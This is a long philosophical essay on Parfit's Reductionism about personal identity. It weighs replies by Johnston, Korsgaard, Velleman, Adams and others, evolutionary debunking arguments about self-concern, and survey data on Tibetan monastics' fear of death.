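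This rejoinder seems to overlook part of Parfit's claim, which was about someone who knows the other facts, understands the concept of a person *and has no false beliefs about what persons are*. We need evidence to rule out souls, just as we would need evidence to rule out a wood-spirit that binds the trees together. Once we have ruled out the spirit, "there is a copse" adds nothing to what we know about the hill. The rejoinder shows that Reductionism is an empirical view, but not that identity would be something extra if Reductionism were true.

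The narrower principle faces a different difficulty. A chess player who knows the rules and sees where the pieces are can work out that it is checkmate, so the checkmate is merely conceptual in relation to the position. Yet she cares where her bishop is only because that makes it checkmate. Parfit could say that checkmate matters only because people invented a game and agreed to care about winning it, but a follower of Johnston might accept something similar about persons.

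If Johnston is right, Reductionism should not change our self-concern. Even if Parfit is right, the argument from below does not settle whether the continuities matter in themselves, so anyone who accepts the Moderate Claim can accept Parfit's argument and still keep most of their self-concern. Johnston's defence is most useful to someone who agrees with Swinburne that the continuities have no value of their own.

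### Hidalgo's Buddhist reply

Hidalgo tries to keep Parfit's conclusion by denying that anything ever consists in anything else. He follows the philosopher Mark Siderits's interpretation of Buddhist thought, on which wholes do not ultimately exist. A whole cannot be identical with its parts, because it is one thing and they are many. If it is distinct from them, it seems to get all its properties from them, so there is no need to believe in it. Only simple elements called dharmas ultimately exist, such as a particular redness or a particular feeling of pain. Persons are useful fictions, like heaps. On this view, no fact is made up of other facts, so Johnston's objection about particles does not apply.

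Johnston could object that a dharma matters no more than a quark does. Hidalgo answers that painfulness is itself a dharma and is bad in itself, and that pleasure is good. This is an advantage over physics, where nothing at the bottom level seems good or bad. A serious drawback is that Hidalgo must also deny that laptops and chariots ultimately exist. Without persons, there are also no rights or special duties to friends, only impersonal reasons to reduce suffering and promote pleasure. Hidalgo does not claim to have shown that this view is better than Parfit's overall.

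Hidalgo thinks we should have less self-concern but remain prudent. A series of mental states that thinks of itself as one lasting person will look after its health and save for retirement. This reduces suffering, so he thinks we should go on thinking this way. But he also argues that the future pain of "my" series is no worse than anyone else's, and that we should fear death less.

### Wolf and Adams on whole lives

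Hidalgo defends prudence by its good effects. Susan Wolf had similarly argued in 1986 that the world is better if people care about persons, although she wanted to justify much more concern than Hidalgo does. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a critical notice of *Reasons and Persons*, reports that Parfit had converted Wolf to Reductionism without lessening her interest in persons at all. She also suggested that we care about persons because they can live interesting, admirable and rewarding lives, whereas a one-minute slice of a person or an experience cannot live a life.

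Her best example is bringing up children. A girl of four is only weakly connected to the woman she will be at forty. If love were proportional to connectedness, her parents would love that woman very little compared with the child, and it would be hard to see why they should make the child unhappy now for the woman's sake. Yet parents do this constantly, and nobody thinks they are confused.

Parfit replied in the same year that the good effects of a desire cannot show that the desire is rational. At most they give us a reason to try to have it or keep it. He imagines a man who would choose severe pain on any other day over mild pain on a future Tuesday. If a millionaire paid him to keep this attitude, he would have an excellent reason to keep it, but the attitude would be as irrational as before.

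This reply is correct, but it applies just as much to Parfit's own change of attitude. He found that he cared more about other people and minded his own death less, but these good effects can't show that weaker self-concern is justified either. The reply also doesn't address Wolf's point that only persons can live lives. Adams notes that Parfit mentioned this point in a footnote but did not answer it.

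Adams regards his whole life as a project, which his parents began and he later took over. This lets him marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage or start a piece of scholarship that will take twenty years. He can also hope to change in ways he cannot foresee, even though such change will weaken his connectedness to his later self. His concern for his future does not vary with ordinary changes in connectedness, although a radical enough loss of it might put some possible future outside the project.

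Adams thinks it rational to care in this way because people can use the concepts involved to interpret their lives, make plausible judgments and pursue what they most value with some hope of success. This creates a presumption that the concern is rational, though not a proof. Adams allows that it might be irrational if, for example, we discovered that the earlier stages of a person have no causal influence on the later ones. He does not think we can learn much from My Division and similar cases, since what it makes sense to care about in a world where people regularly split in two may be quite different from what it makes sense to care about in ours.

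The presumption may not be very strong. Gentlemen who fought duels also had a concept of honour that worked, since they could use it to interpret their lives and agree about who had insulted whom. We still think they were wrong to care about it so much. Adams can reply that the objections to duelling are obvious, whereas nobody has shown what is wrong with caring about a whole life.

Adams and Parfit disagree less about the distant future than they appear to. Parfit argued in 1984 that it need not be irrational to care less about our distant, weakly connected future. Adams does not wish to dispute this, and claims only that it is also reasonable to care equally. But by 1986 Parfit said he had argued that it is irrational to care a great deal about personal identity, and Adams rejects that view.

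Adams also finds a gap in one of Parfit's arguments about punishment, and the corresponding argument for the Extreme Claim has the same gap. Parfit supposed that there is a further fact and that, after My Division, the original man is Righty. A believer in the further fact can then deny that Lefty deserves punishment for the man's crimes. Parfit inferred that if there is never a further fact, one can defensibly deny that anyone deserves punishment. Adams calls this a non sequitur, because ordinary criminals *are* the people who committed the crimes, whether or not their identity is deep. Likewise, the original man may have no reason for self-concern about Lefty simply because Lefty is somebody else. It doesn't follow that I have no reason for self-concern about the person who will wake up in my bed tomorrow, because that person will be me on any view.

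Parfit summed up his book by saying that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal. He hoped that people who cared less about who has an experience would care more about the quality of experiences in general. Adams doubts this. He thinks we care about the quality of experiences mostly because we care about the people who have them. A woman who lost interest in her life as a whole might care less about what she would feel next year, without caring any more about what her neighbours would feel.

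Parfit could say that Wolf's self-concern would weaken if she reflected adequately on Reductionism. But Wolf could equally say that Parfit has not reflected adequately, and Adams remarks that this is "a game that any number can play". Adams mentions Kierkegaard, who thought that being the same self in any significant sense requires repenting of one's past and constantly renewing one's commitment. Kierkegaard was probably not a Reductionist, but he agreed with Parfit that the unity that matters depends on psychological connections, and this made him care more about that unity. Adams and Wolf think that Reductionism should not change our self-concern.

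### Korsgaard on acting as one person

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard accepts for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her the same subject as the person who will have her body next year. She argues that she must still, for practical reasons, treat that person as herself.

She first considers what unifies a person at a single moment. A person has many desires at any time, and some of them conflict. If the two halves of someone's brain sent the limbs incompatible orders, neither would get anything done. They share one body, so they have to agree. Someone who deliberates also thinks of herself as choosing between her desires rather than waiting to see which is strongest, so she needs a way of choosing that she regards as her own. A person can be unified in both these ways without having a soul.

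The same reasoning extends over time because almost everything worth doing, such as having a career or a friendship, takes time. If a series of agents occupied my body, each would need the others' cooperation to have any kind of life. Korsgaard thinks even this concedes too much, because it assumes that the present agent already has aims of its own that stop at the present. Someone who is writing a book identifies with the person who will finish it. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person.

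Parfit compared persons to nations, but Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state. By a nation she means people with a shared history and traditions. They become a state when they adopt a constitution, which gives them a way to settle disputes and plan together. A state is no deeper than a nation, but it has a more definite identity because people need it to have one.

Her account also gives more weight to some psychological connections than to others. A conviction that a person has examined and endorsed is more truly her own than one left over from childhood. She can also change drastically and remain the same person if she brings the changes about herself. The Russian socialist's wife would then have to ask how he lost his ideals. If he reconsidered them and changed his mind, he is still the man she married. This is much less clear if they faded as he grew older and more comfortable,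 without his ever deciding anything.

Korsgaard gives a good reason to plan for the future, but perhaps not a reason to dread it. A cabinet must make commitments that later ministers will have to keep, yet its members need not dread what those ministers will go through. Pain is the hardest case, because a dying man with no plans left may dread a week of agony as much as anyone would, even though there is nothing for him to do during it. Korsgaard says that physical pain seems to have less to do with which person one is than almost any other mental event, and that we care about it largely because we identify with the animals we also are. She adds that people can suffer pain with more or less courage, so even suffering is partly something they do. But the dying man's main fear is not that he will lack courage. If all self-concern came from agency, we would be close to Perry's view that I have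 a special reason to avoid my own pain only when it would interfere with my projects. Korsgaard's argument implies no change in prudence, but it gives little support to the fear of pain.

### Velleman's four questions

David Velleman thinks that part of the trouble lies in the phrase "what matters in survival". Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, finds Parfit using it for four different questions:

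- Why should I have a first-personal interest in surviving?
- Why should I have first-personal concern for the self who will survive?
- What is it about my present self that is worth preserving in later selves?
- What kind of survival is worth wanting?

A man may expect to become dull and mean in old age. He may see nothing in that old man worth preserving and little appeal in living the old man's life, but he can still shudder at the thought of the old man's toothache. Neither judgment affects his concern for the self who will survive.

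Velleman applies this to the dying man in the Branch-Line Case. Much of what the man values about his life will continue through his Replica, but this doesn't show that he should look forward to the Replica's experiences. Parfit admitted that the man would find it hard to direct his concern back up to the moment of division and then down the other branch. Velleman believes there is a good reason for this. Information travels only forwards in time, so nothing the dying man experiences now can reach the Replica's memory.

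Velleman explains why this matters by comparing a dream with a memory. He once dreamed that he was Wittgenstein brandishing a poker at Karl Popper. The "I" in the dream was Wittgenstein only because the dreamer somehow stipulated it. Velleman also remembers his grandfather taking him to the Empire State Building when he was six and people called him Jamie. This memory needs no stipulation. It is a trace of what Jamie saw, as a print is a trace of what was in front of the camera, so Velleman can think of Jamie as "me" without first picking him out in some other way. He suggests that such connections, which are causal and involve no further fact, are what matter in personal survival.

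On this account, resemblance matters much less than Parfit supposed. A distorted photograph of the Empire State Building is still a photograph of it. Similarly, I can become very different in forty years and still be on first-personal terms with the person I am now. This is another reason to doubt Parfit's connectedness discount, since our horror at losing our memories, loves and character bears on what is worth preserving, not on whose pain to dread.

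Parfit's sleeping-pill case raises a problem for Velleman. A man who has taken the pill will wake up with no memory of a half-hour before he slept, just as a Replica will have no memory of what the dying man is experiencing. Yet during that half-hour, the man would be right to worry about having a hangover in the morning. Either some connection other than memory is enough for first-personal concern, or Velleman has to say that this worry is misplaced. Apart from cases like this, Velleman's account leaves ordinary self-concern much as it was.

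### Johnston's *Surviving Death*

Johnston later changed his mind about the self. Hidalgo notes that Johnston still thinks identity matters in its own right and stands by his criticisms of Parfit, but in *Surviving Death* (2010) he abandons the commonsense view he had defended. In *Selfless Persons*, Baker (2015) interprets Johnston's new argument as an attempt to show that self-concern is irrational.

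When a person wakes, a perspective opens up with some furniture and a torso in it. Johnston calls this an arena of presence. We assume that the same arena opens every day and that a lasting self is at its centre. Steven Luper's *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* retells Johnston's comparison with a gangster film, in which the images on the celluloid are real but no gangster persists from one to the next. Baker reconstructs the consequence for self-concern as follows. I care about being me, which means being at the centre of this arena and not merely being a certain human being. But the centre is only a point on which appearances seem to converge, like the vanishing point in a painting, and is not part of the world. So it is irrational to care about it. Johnston describes the thought that there is nothing real to being you as "even more terrifying than death", whereas Parfit found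 his own conclusion liberating.

On Johnston's view, persons still exist, but nature does not settle which future person I will be. That depends on whom I identify with, meaning whose future interests I am disposed to treat as starting points in my practical reasoning. Johnston argues that our responses help determine who we are, much as they help determine which surfaces are red. Most people identify only with one human being's future, and they cease to exist when that human being dies. An extremely good person gives everyone's interests the same weight as her own, so Johnston concludes that she literally survives her death, in what he calls "the onward rush of Mankind". People who are merely good do not survive, but they can take comfort that others will flourish.

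Luper doubts that goodness is so consoling. A good person can see that her own death harms her, and she also cares about other people, nearly all of whom will die too soon. She therefore has more deaths to regret than a selfish person. Very few people are impartial enough to survive in Johnston's sense, so nearly all good people will share the fate of the wicked. Johnston replied that he meant to show that good people are not "patsies" and are much better off in the face of death than the self-involved, not that justice and benefit coincide.

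Baker agrees with Johnston that there are no selves, but thinks he rejects too much. She argues that nobody can count other people's interests equally with her own unless she can think of herself as herself. Baker therefore accepts that there are persons, who have an irreducible first-person perspective, but denies that this perspective justifies any special concern for oneself.

Another difficulty is that if my pattern of concern determines who I will be, then who I will be cannot justify my concern. On this view, the boy who starts to smoke and does not care about the old man with lung disease seems to have made no mistake, because if he really doesn't identify with the old man, the old man isn't him. Identification also doesn't bring anticipation. The extremely good woman will work as hard to prevent a stranger's pain as her own, but she won't lie awake expecting to feel the stranger's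 pain. Johnston has described a wider circle of practical concern, and calling this survival is a further step.

### Uncertainty about who one is

The unsigned 2026 essay *An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity* argues from self-interest for a wider conception of the self. It is weaker than the other work on this subject, because its author calls it speculative and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it for relying on a language model. The idea is still worth considering because it does not require people to be good.

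The essay contrasts closed individualism, the view that each subject is separate, with open individualism, the view that there is in some sense only one subject, present in everybody. The two would feel the same from the inside, so a rational agent cannot give open individualism a probability of zero and must allow some chance that a stranger's pain is his own. Even a completely selfish person therefore has a stake in everyone's welfare.

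Suppose a selfish man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that open individualism is true, and he can avoid 10 units of pain by inflicting 10 units on each of several strangers. He then counts each stranger's pain as 0.1 units of his own. He may inflict the pain on fifty strangers, which gives him an expected 5 units, but not on two hundred, which gives him an expected 20. This is roughly the essay's intended result, which permits ordinary self-interest but rules out large-scale exploitation. But the threshold depends entirely on the probability, for which the essay gives no figure. At one in a million, he could inflict the pain on nearly a million people.

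The essay also argues that no one can be certain that experience ends at death, because no one could ever observe that it had. This proves little, since I can be very confident of things I will never observe, such as that I won't be alive in the year 2300.

A more serious problem is that the argument begins from Reductionism but treats "Will that pain be mine?" as a question with a hidden answer. A Reductionist who knows all the physical and psychological facts about me and the stranger has no uncertainty left for the 1 per cent to measure. The selfish man can be uncertain only if he thinks that Reductionism may be false and that some further fact may make the stranger's experiences his. The argument therefore widens the self only for people who still think there may be a deep self.

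## What the evolution of self-concern does and does not show

The critics who say that self-concern needs no deep self still have to explain why everyone has it, and natural selection offers an explanation. Parfit pointed out that animals with no special concern for their own futures would be more likely to die before passing on their genes, so we should expect to find such concern whether or not anyone has a good reason for it. He also thought that we might briefly "stun" this concern by thinking hard about the arguments, but that it would soon revive.

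Parfit thinks the evolutionary origin of self-concern neither supports it nor counts against it. Fear of snakes presumably evolved too, but that doesn't settle whether a particular snake is dangerous. The origin does undermine one argument, which is that self-concern must be justified because we all have it. We would all have it even if it were unjustified, so the fact that we do isn't evidence that it is justified, though it may be.

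The exception weakens Butler's refutation. Perhaps no sane person could stop looking after their health because of a theory about the self. But natural selection would explain this even if the theory were true, so it is no evidence against the theory. Wolf and Adams are in a better position because they appeal to what concern for whole lives enables people to do, rather than to how many people have it.

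### Why the feeling might revive

Kaj_Sotala (2013), in *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity*, suggests a mechanism for the revival Parfit predicted. On this account, human behaviour comes from an old system that learns from rewards and a newer one that reasons abstractly. The old system predicts what the organism will experience, so it can't weigh an evening of computer games against next month's exam unless something counts as "me" next month. Because abstract reasoning easily goes wrong, evolution left the old system with most of the control over behaviour, and the brain rebuilds a sense of self whenever something disrupts it.

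Sotala takes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines deciding that only the future versions of himself who win the lottery count as him. The next day he would still look at the losing numbers and feel that something had gone wrong, because changing the definition would not change what he expects to experience.

Sotala offered this as speculation and, when asked, said it was "just logic so far". If it is roughly right, philosophical arguments have little effect on dread because they mostly affect a different system from the one that produces it. That would explain why self-concern persists despite those arguments, without justifying it.

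### The argument against egoism

Parfit's neutrality is fairly mild. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution counts against self-interest but not against impartial concern for others.

They start from a problem that drove Sidgwick to despair at the end of *Methods of Ethics*. He found two principles equally evident on reflection: rational egoism, on which each person should aim only at his own good, and universal benevolence, on which he should aim at the good of all and count his own for no more than anybody else's. Since the two often conflict, Sidgwick concluded that we cannot always determine by reason what to do, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason.

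De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to resolve the dualism with an argument they adapt from the philosopher Sharon Street. Street held that natural selection shaped our values to help us reproduce, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these values also happened to be objectively true. Darwin had suggested that if people lived as bees do, mothers would think it a duty to kill their fertile daughters. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of this but exempt one principle:

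1. If a process that doesn't track truth explains why a principle seems evident, its seeming evident gives us no reason to believe it.
2. Natural selection doesn't track moral truth, and it explains why egoism seems evident, because creatures that look after themselves tend to leave more descendants.
3. Natural selection does not explain why universal benevolence seems evident, because people who make sacrifices for strangers tend to leave fewer.
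4. The best explanation is that we grasp universal benevolence by reason. Reason evolved because it solved practical problems, and the ability to see moral truths came in the same package, like the ability to do advanced mathematics.
5. So where the two principles conflict, we should trust universal benevolence.

If this works, a person could come to give their own future less priority over other people's without having any view about personal identity.

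The fourth step is the weakest. In *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, Hauskeller (2015) objects that if belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a generally useful ability to reason, that already explains the belief, and adding that it is true gains us nothing. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, Hooker (2016) suggests that the belief might have spread through the idea of a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim only that a principle evolution can't explain deserves more trust than a rival it can explain, not that such a principle must be true. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a later reply to critics, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) call their case "persuasive but not decisive".

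Defenders of evolutionary debunking arguments have a good reply to the common objection that evolution also explains our ability to add, which leads nobody to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. An ancestor who saw five lions go into a cave and four come out needed to work out that one was still inside. False arithmetic would have been harmful, so selection for useful arithmetic was also selection for true arithmetic. It is much harder to see how false beliefs about what we have reason to do would have harmed anyone's chances of reproducing.

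### Egoism and self-concern

Crisp (2025) says in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that we should expect natural selection to produce concern for one's relatives as well as oneself. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, but not for one brother, since a brother shares on average half of his genes and a cousin an eighth. Hooker imagines a man too old to father more children who can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. Egoism implies that he should help himself, but helping his daughter would do the most to pass on his genes.

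Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that egoism is not the principle we should expect evolution to select, but they argue that it is easier to explain than universal benevolence. A man who saves his own life can usually go on to help his children or have more of them, whereas sacrifices for strangers seldom bring this advantage.

This dispute matters less for self-concern than for egoism, the doctrine that only one's own good counts. Someone can dread his own operation far more than a stranger's and still be ready to die for his daughter. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, observes that a better target for the argument would be the common belief that we have reason to give priority to our own good and our family's. Evolution plausibly explains that belief, so the second step is more secure when applied to self-concern than when applied to egoism.

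Evolution explains some parts of self-concern better than others. It easily explains why a woman of thirty dreads an injury tomorrow. It is less clear why it would make her give full weight to a pain she will feel at eighty-five, long after she could have children. By de Lazari-Radek and Singer's test, then, her concern for her distant old age seems more trustworthy than her dread of tomorrow. Parfit's connectedness discount, by contrast, allows her to care less about her old age. The two arguments against self-concern therefore weaken different parts of it.

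### The badness of pain

Kahane grants, for the sake of argument, everything de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe about what evolution can and cannot explain. He objects that universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge this gap. Utilitarians normally fill it with claims such as "pain is bad", but that judgment has one of the most obvious evolutionary explanations of any value judgment. Street gives the example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would leave few descendants.

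If an evolutionary origin undermines my belief that my own pain deserves priority, it should also undermine my belief that pain is bad. I would then have to give everyone's good equal weight without knowing whether relieving their pain would do them any good. Kahane allows that some ideals might survive this argument, such as a life of celibate communion with God, but these are not the ideals Singer has long defended.

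De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied in advance that if evolution can explain away every theory of well-being, we are left with whatever other reasons we had for preferring one to another. Kahane responds with the example of people who disagree about why their cult leader is great, then discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than resume their disagreement.

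The obvious ways of defending the belief that pain is bad also defend self-concern. We might argue that pain still seems bad on careful reflection, but Sidgwick reflected very carefully and still found egoism compelling. We might argue that we may rely on our deepest convictions when answering a sceptic, but for many people the priority of their own lives and families is one of those convictions. Or we might deny that there are objective truths about value for our evolved beliefs to miss. Then evolutionary explanations threaten neither belief, and universal benevolence becomes harder to defend.

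In a footnote, Kahane considers the more promising response that perhaps we can feel that pain is bad, and so don't need to trust any evolved opinion about it. He answers that knowing what pain is like is not the same as having access to its badness, and that evolution could still explain why we believe it is bad. This will probably not satisfy defenders of introspection. If they are right, de Lazari-Radek and Singer can defend the belief that pain is bad without also defending self-concern. I might learn by introspection that pain is awful, but not that it matters more because it is mine, since I can introspect only my own pains and have no others to compare them with.

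Unless there is some such asymmetry, an argument from origins that weakens self-concern also weakens our beliefs about what is good. As Kahane points out, a disposition to promote one's own good would have been little use to an animal with no view of what its good was, so evolution must have produced the two together. Parfit hoped that people who cared less about *who* suffers would care more about suffering. But this argument would remove their reason to care more, because it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad.

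Hauskeller thinks that ordinary prudence would still be rational even if an argument from origins succeeded. If I want to survive, and have to look after myself to do so, it is rational for me to look after myself, whether or not it is objectively true that I ought to. This reply assumes that I want to survive. It would reassure most people, but it gives someone whose wish to survive has faded no reason to want it back.

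### Crisp's change of mind

Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in a 2006 book but now has doubts about the rationality of self-interest. He compares two choices. In the first, I can produce more happiness or less, and nothing else is at stake. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that I have a reason to produce more. In the second, either I do better and an innocent stranger does worse, or the reverse. Here he is more inclined to suspect that evolution explains why I think I have a reason to favour myself.

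Crisp then imagines that we visit two planets. The inhabitants of one throw away happiness for no reason, while those of the other readily sacrifice their own good for others and give no weight to whose good it is. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the wasteful people than that of the unselfish ones.

I think most readers would agree with him. If the unselfish people are making no mistake, then reason doesn't require special concern for oneself, but it doesn't follow that those of us who have such concern are mistaken.

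### Unreliable origins and false beliefs

Crisp also doubts egoism because it depends on a common-sense view of personal identity that may be false. This doubt differs from the evolutionary one. Suppose a man is sure that his house is worth a million pounds because an estate agent told him so. If he learns that the agent tells every client the same thing, he loses his evidence, though the figure may still be correct. The evolutionary argument is similar, since its claim is only that we would have self-concern whether or not it was justified. If the man learns instead that the house lacks the planning permission he thought it had, he has found a mistake in the valuation itself. The Reductionist argument is meant to reveal a mistake of this second kind, namely that self-concern rests on a false belief in a further fact.

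Neither argument entails the other. If people had souls, natural selection would still have favoured those who looked after themselves, and their self-concern might be entirely justified. If Reductionism is true, the belief in a further fact would still be false even if people had learned their self-concern from their parents instead of getting it from evolution.

The evolutionary argument and Reductionism can nevertheless support each other. Most people feel certain that any future person must be either them or somebody else, and a Non-Reductionist may treat this certainty as evidence against Reductionism. If Sotala is right that our brains need a definite "me" to plan, we would probably feel certain even if Reductionism were true. Reductionism can also cast doubt on self-concern without casting doubt on pain, which the evolutionary argument could not do. A future pain will hurt just as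 much if there is no further fact about identity, but I may have less reason to treat it as special just because it will be mine.

Even so, Crisp sees no obvious reason why an egoist who becomes a Reductionist should change his ways. Such an egoist can say that rationality requires him to make this series of experiences go as well as possible, and to care equally about every part of it. Crisp thinks egoism is harder to defend on a Buddhist view on which there are only moments of consciousness and no lasting self. A world with more well-being is still better on that view, but it is hard to say whom the egoist is supposed to benefit. However, Crisp expects actions and reasons for action to disappear along with the self, which is a serious drawback of the view.

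The evolutionary account also creates a difficulty for the Reductionist argument. If animals with no beliefs about personal identity have some concern for their own futures, self-concern can't simply be a product of the belief in a further fact. The critics can compare people to the husband who would have loved his wife whatever he thought about heaven. A Reductionist might answer that only a further fact could justify self-concern, whatever causes it. But this is the Extreme Claim, which Parfit thought one could defensibly deny.

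A less ambitious answer is that human self-concern is a mixture of a dread of pain, which people may share with other animals, and a further concern that depends on believing that their own existence is deep and all-or-nothing. Giving up that belief should then weaken the further concern and leave the inherited dread much as it was. Parfit's report about himself fits this fairly well, since his death came to trouble him less but he did not become calm about future pain.

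## Reports and surveys of people who deny a lasting self

The best-known account of the effects of Reductionism is Parfit's own. While he still believed in the further fact, he writes, "My life seemed like a glass tunnel", and he was moving through it faster every year towards darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared and he was in the open air. His life was still separate from other people's, but less so, and they seemed closer. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about theirs, and his death seemed less bad.

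The passage describes two changes, and either could happen without the other. Someone might mind dying less and be no kinder to her neighbours. Similarly, Adams doubted that people who lost interest in their own lives would care more about anyone else's.

### Parfit, Nagel and Hume

Parfit did not fully lose his old belief. His arguments convinced him that Reductionism is true, but he thought that at some lower level he would always have doubts. He compared himself to someone looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, who is afraid despite knowing he is in no danger. He was surest about My Division and the middle of the Combined Spectrum, and less sure about Teletransportation. He suspected that when he was about to press the button, he might change his mind and pay more to go by spaceship.

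Parfit could strengthen the effect for a while by imagining that he was about to have one of the operations in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, then going over the arguments until he was again convinced that "Am I about to die?" was an empty question. This briefly suppressed his concern for his future. He thought the technique would be useful if he were facing torture or a firing squad at dawn. It seems to depend on attention as well as belief, since Parfit remained a Reductionist after the calm wore off. Prayer or an absorbing novel might give a condemned man some of the same relief.

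According to Parfit, the philosopher Thomas Nagel once claimed that nobody could believe Reductionism even if it were true. The Buddha held that believing it is very hard but possible, and Parfit took his own case as evidence that the Buddha was right. Whether his case answers Nagel depends on what believing something involves. A man at a skyscraper window can be afraid and still believe that he is safe, as he shows by staying there and being willing to bet that the glass will hold. By that standard, Parfit believed Reductionism. But if a belief about the self has to govern what a person dreads, Parfit's remaining doubts look rather like what Nagel predicted.

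Hume's reflections left him "environed with the deepest darkness". Parfit may be right to blame Hume's wider scepticism for this, but the two men also differed in temperament and much else, and nobody can separate these influences by comparing two people. Johnston, who also came to deny a lasting self, found the thought more terrifying than death. The doctrine evidently doesn't produce the same mood in everyone who accepts it.

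By his own account, Parfit accepted Reductionism and afterwards cared less about his own future. His report is enough to refute the claim that this could never happen, but it is much weaker evidence that Reductionism caused the change. He had worked on these questions for some seventeen years by the time the book appeared, and believing he had solved such a large problem could have cheered him in itself. He was also about forty, when death is usually a distant prospect, and many people of that age are fairly calm about death without having any view about personal identity.

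Parfit still reported the effect eleven years later. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said that when he redescribed his death it "seems to disappear". But he now rejected Butler's inference and said that we do have reason to care about our own futures, though perhaps less reason than some of us think. He expected anticipation in particular to weaken, and thought it might depend on false beliefs about identity.

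In the same interview, Parfit said that metaphysics may change an attitude itself, or only our opinion of whether the attitude is justified. He often got angry with objects and sometimes wanted to kick his car. He knew that this anger was irrational, which made it easier for him to see his anger at people as irrational too. He thought that anger we do not endorse is likely to be less intense and to pass sooner. A Reductionist could likewise regard her fear of death as unjustified. She might feel it as strongly as ever but refuse to base her decisions on it. If we asked her only how frightened she was, we would miss this change.

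### Consolation and grief

Parfit also wrote to console the novelist Joyce Carol Oates after her husband, Raymond Smith, died. He told her what had helped him when someone he loved died. He had reminded himself that dead people are not less real because they are not real now, just as people in New Zealand are not less real because they are not here. Oates thought some people would find such a letter heartless, but she considered it logical for a philosopher who lived by his beliefs.

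The letter relies more on Parfit's view of time than on his view of persons. He had imagined a man who cares about good and bad experiences in the same way whether they are past or future. In the interview with Cogito, he said that such a man would not be disturbed by his approaching death, since he would have his whole life to look back on. If Oates could take this attitude, the years of her marriage would be as good to look back on as they had once been to look forward to. A Reductionist might also redescribe her husband's death in the way Parfit redescribed his own death.

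This consolation seems to work less well for grief than for the fear of one's own death. A woman whose husband dies after a long and painful illness may be sure that death was the best thing for him and still grieve just as deeply. She has lost a relationship that was still going on, and her husband, unlike a friend in New Zealand, cannot answer a letter. Because her grief is not mainly about how bad death was for him, an argument that death is less bad than it seems may not ease it.

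The consolation may also have a drawback. Reductionism makes Parfit's death seem less bad to him by loosening his attachment to his own future. If it eased a widow's grief in the same way, it would loosen her attachment to her husband. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has raised a similar worry about Parfit's imaginary man. If he could enjoy looking back on time with his friends as much as looking forward to it, it isn't clear why he would make the effort to see them again. Parfit could answer that an attitude may be rational even if it is bad for us. This defends the attitude well but does little to defend the consolation, because people offer consolation in order to help.

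Offering Reductionism as consolation might even make grief worse. Many religions teach that the bereaved will meet the dead again. A Reductionist has to tell a widow that her husband's existence never involved what she thought it did, and she may feel that she has lost him twice. Unless she already accepts the view, hearing it from a friend may be like being told that a dead child is in a better place when one doesn't believe in heaven.

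In a Japanese story, Satsujo, an eighteenth-century disciple of the Zen master Hakuin, wept so loudly when her granddaughter died that an old man from the neighbourhood came to reproach her. He said people would wonder why an enlightened woman was carrying on like this. Satsujo called him a fool and told him that her tears were better for the girl than incense, flowers and lamps. The neighbour assumed that someone who had realised there is no lasting self would stop grieving. Satsujo did not think this followed, and a Reductionist who accepts the Moderate Claim can agree with her.

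### A survey of Tibetan monastics

Individual testimony does not show how people who deny a lasting self usually feel. Buddhist monasteries are a natural place to find out. In *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues (2015) describe Buddhist ethical theory as aiming to eliminate egoism by eliminating the sense of self. The same four researchers later published the main survey on the subject, *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018). They predicted that Tibetan monastics would fear death less than other people and value their own lives less relative to others'.

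They gave questionnaires to monastics in two places in India, lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online. They also asked thirty senior Tibetan scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist ought to, so they measured what the doctrine requires as well as what people feel.

In one set of questions about the self, 520 people thought about their personality, likes, beliefs, values and goals, and rated how far they would be the same person in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). In a second set, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that some essential core of the self stays the same throughout life. A separate checklist of ten reasons not to fear death included that no self stays the same over time.

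| Group | Connectedness (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Uses no-self to cope with death | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
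| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Scholars' ideal answer | not given | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | not given |

The monastics denied a lasting self more strongly than any other group. Their answers about a core self did not differ significantly from those the scholars thought correct. Nearly all the monastics said they used the doctrine to reassure themselves about death.

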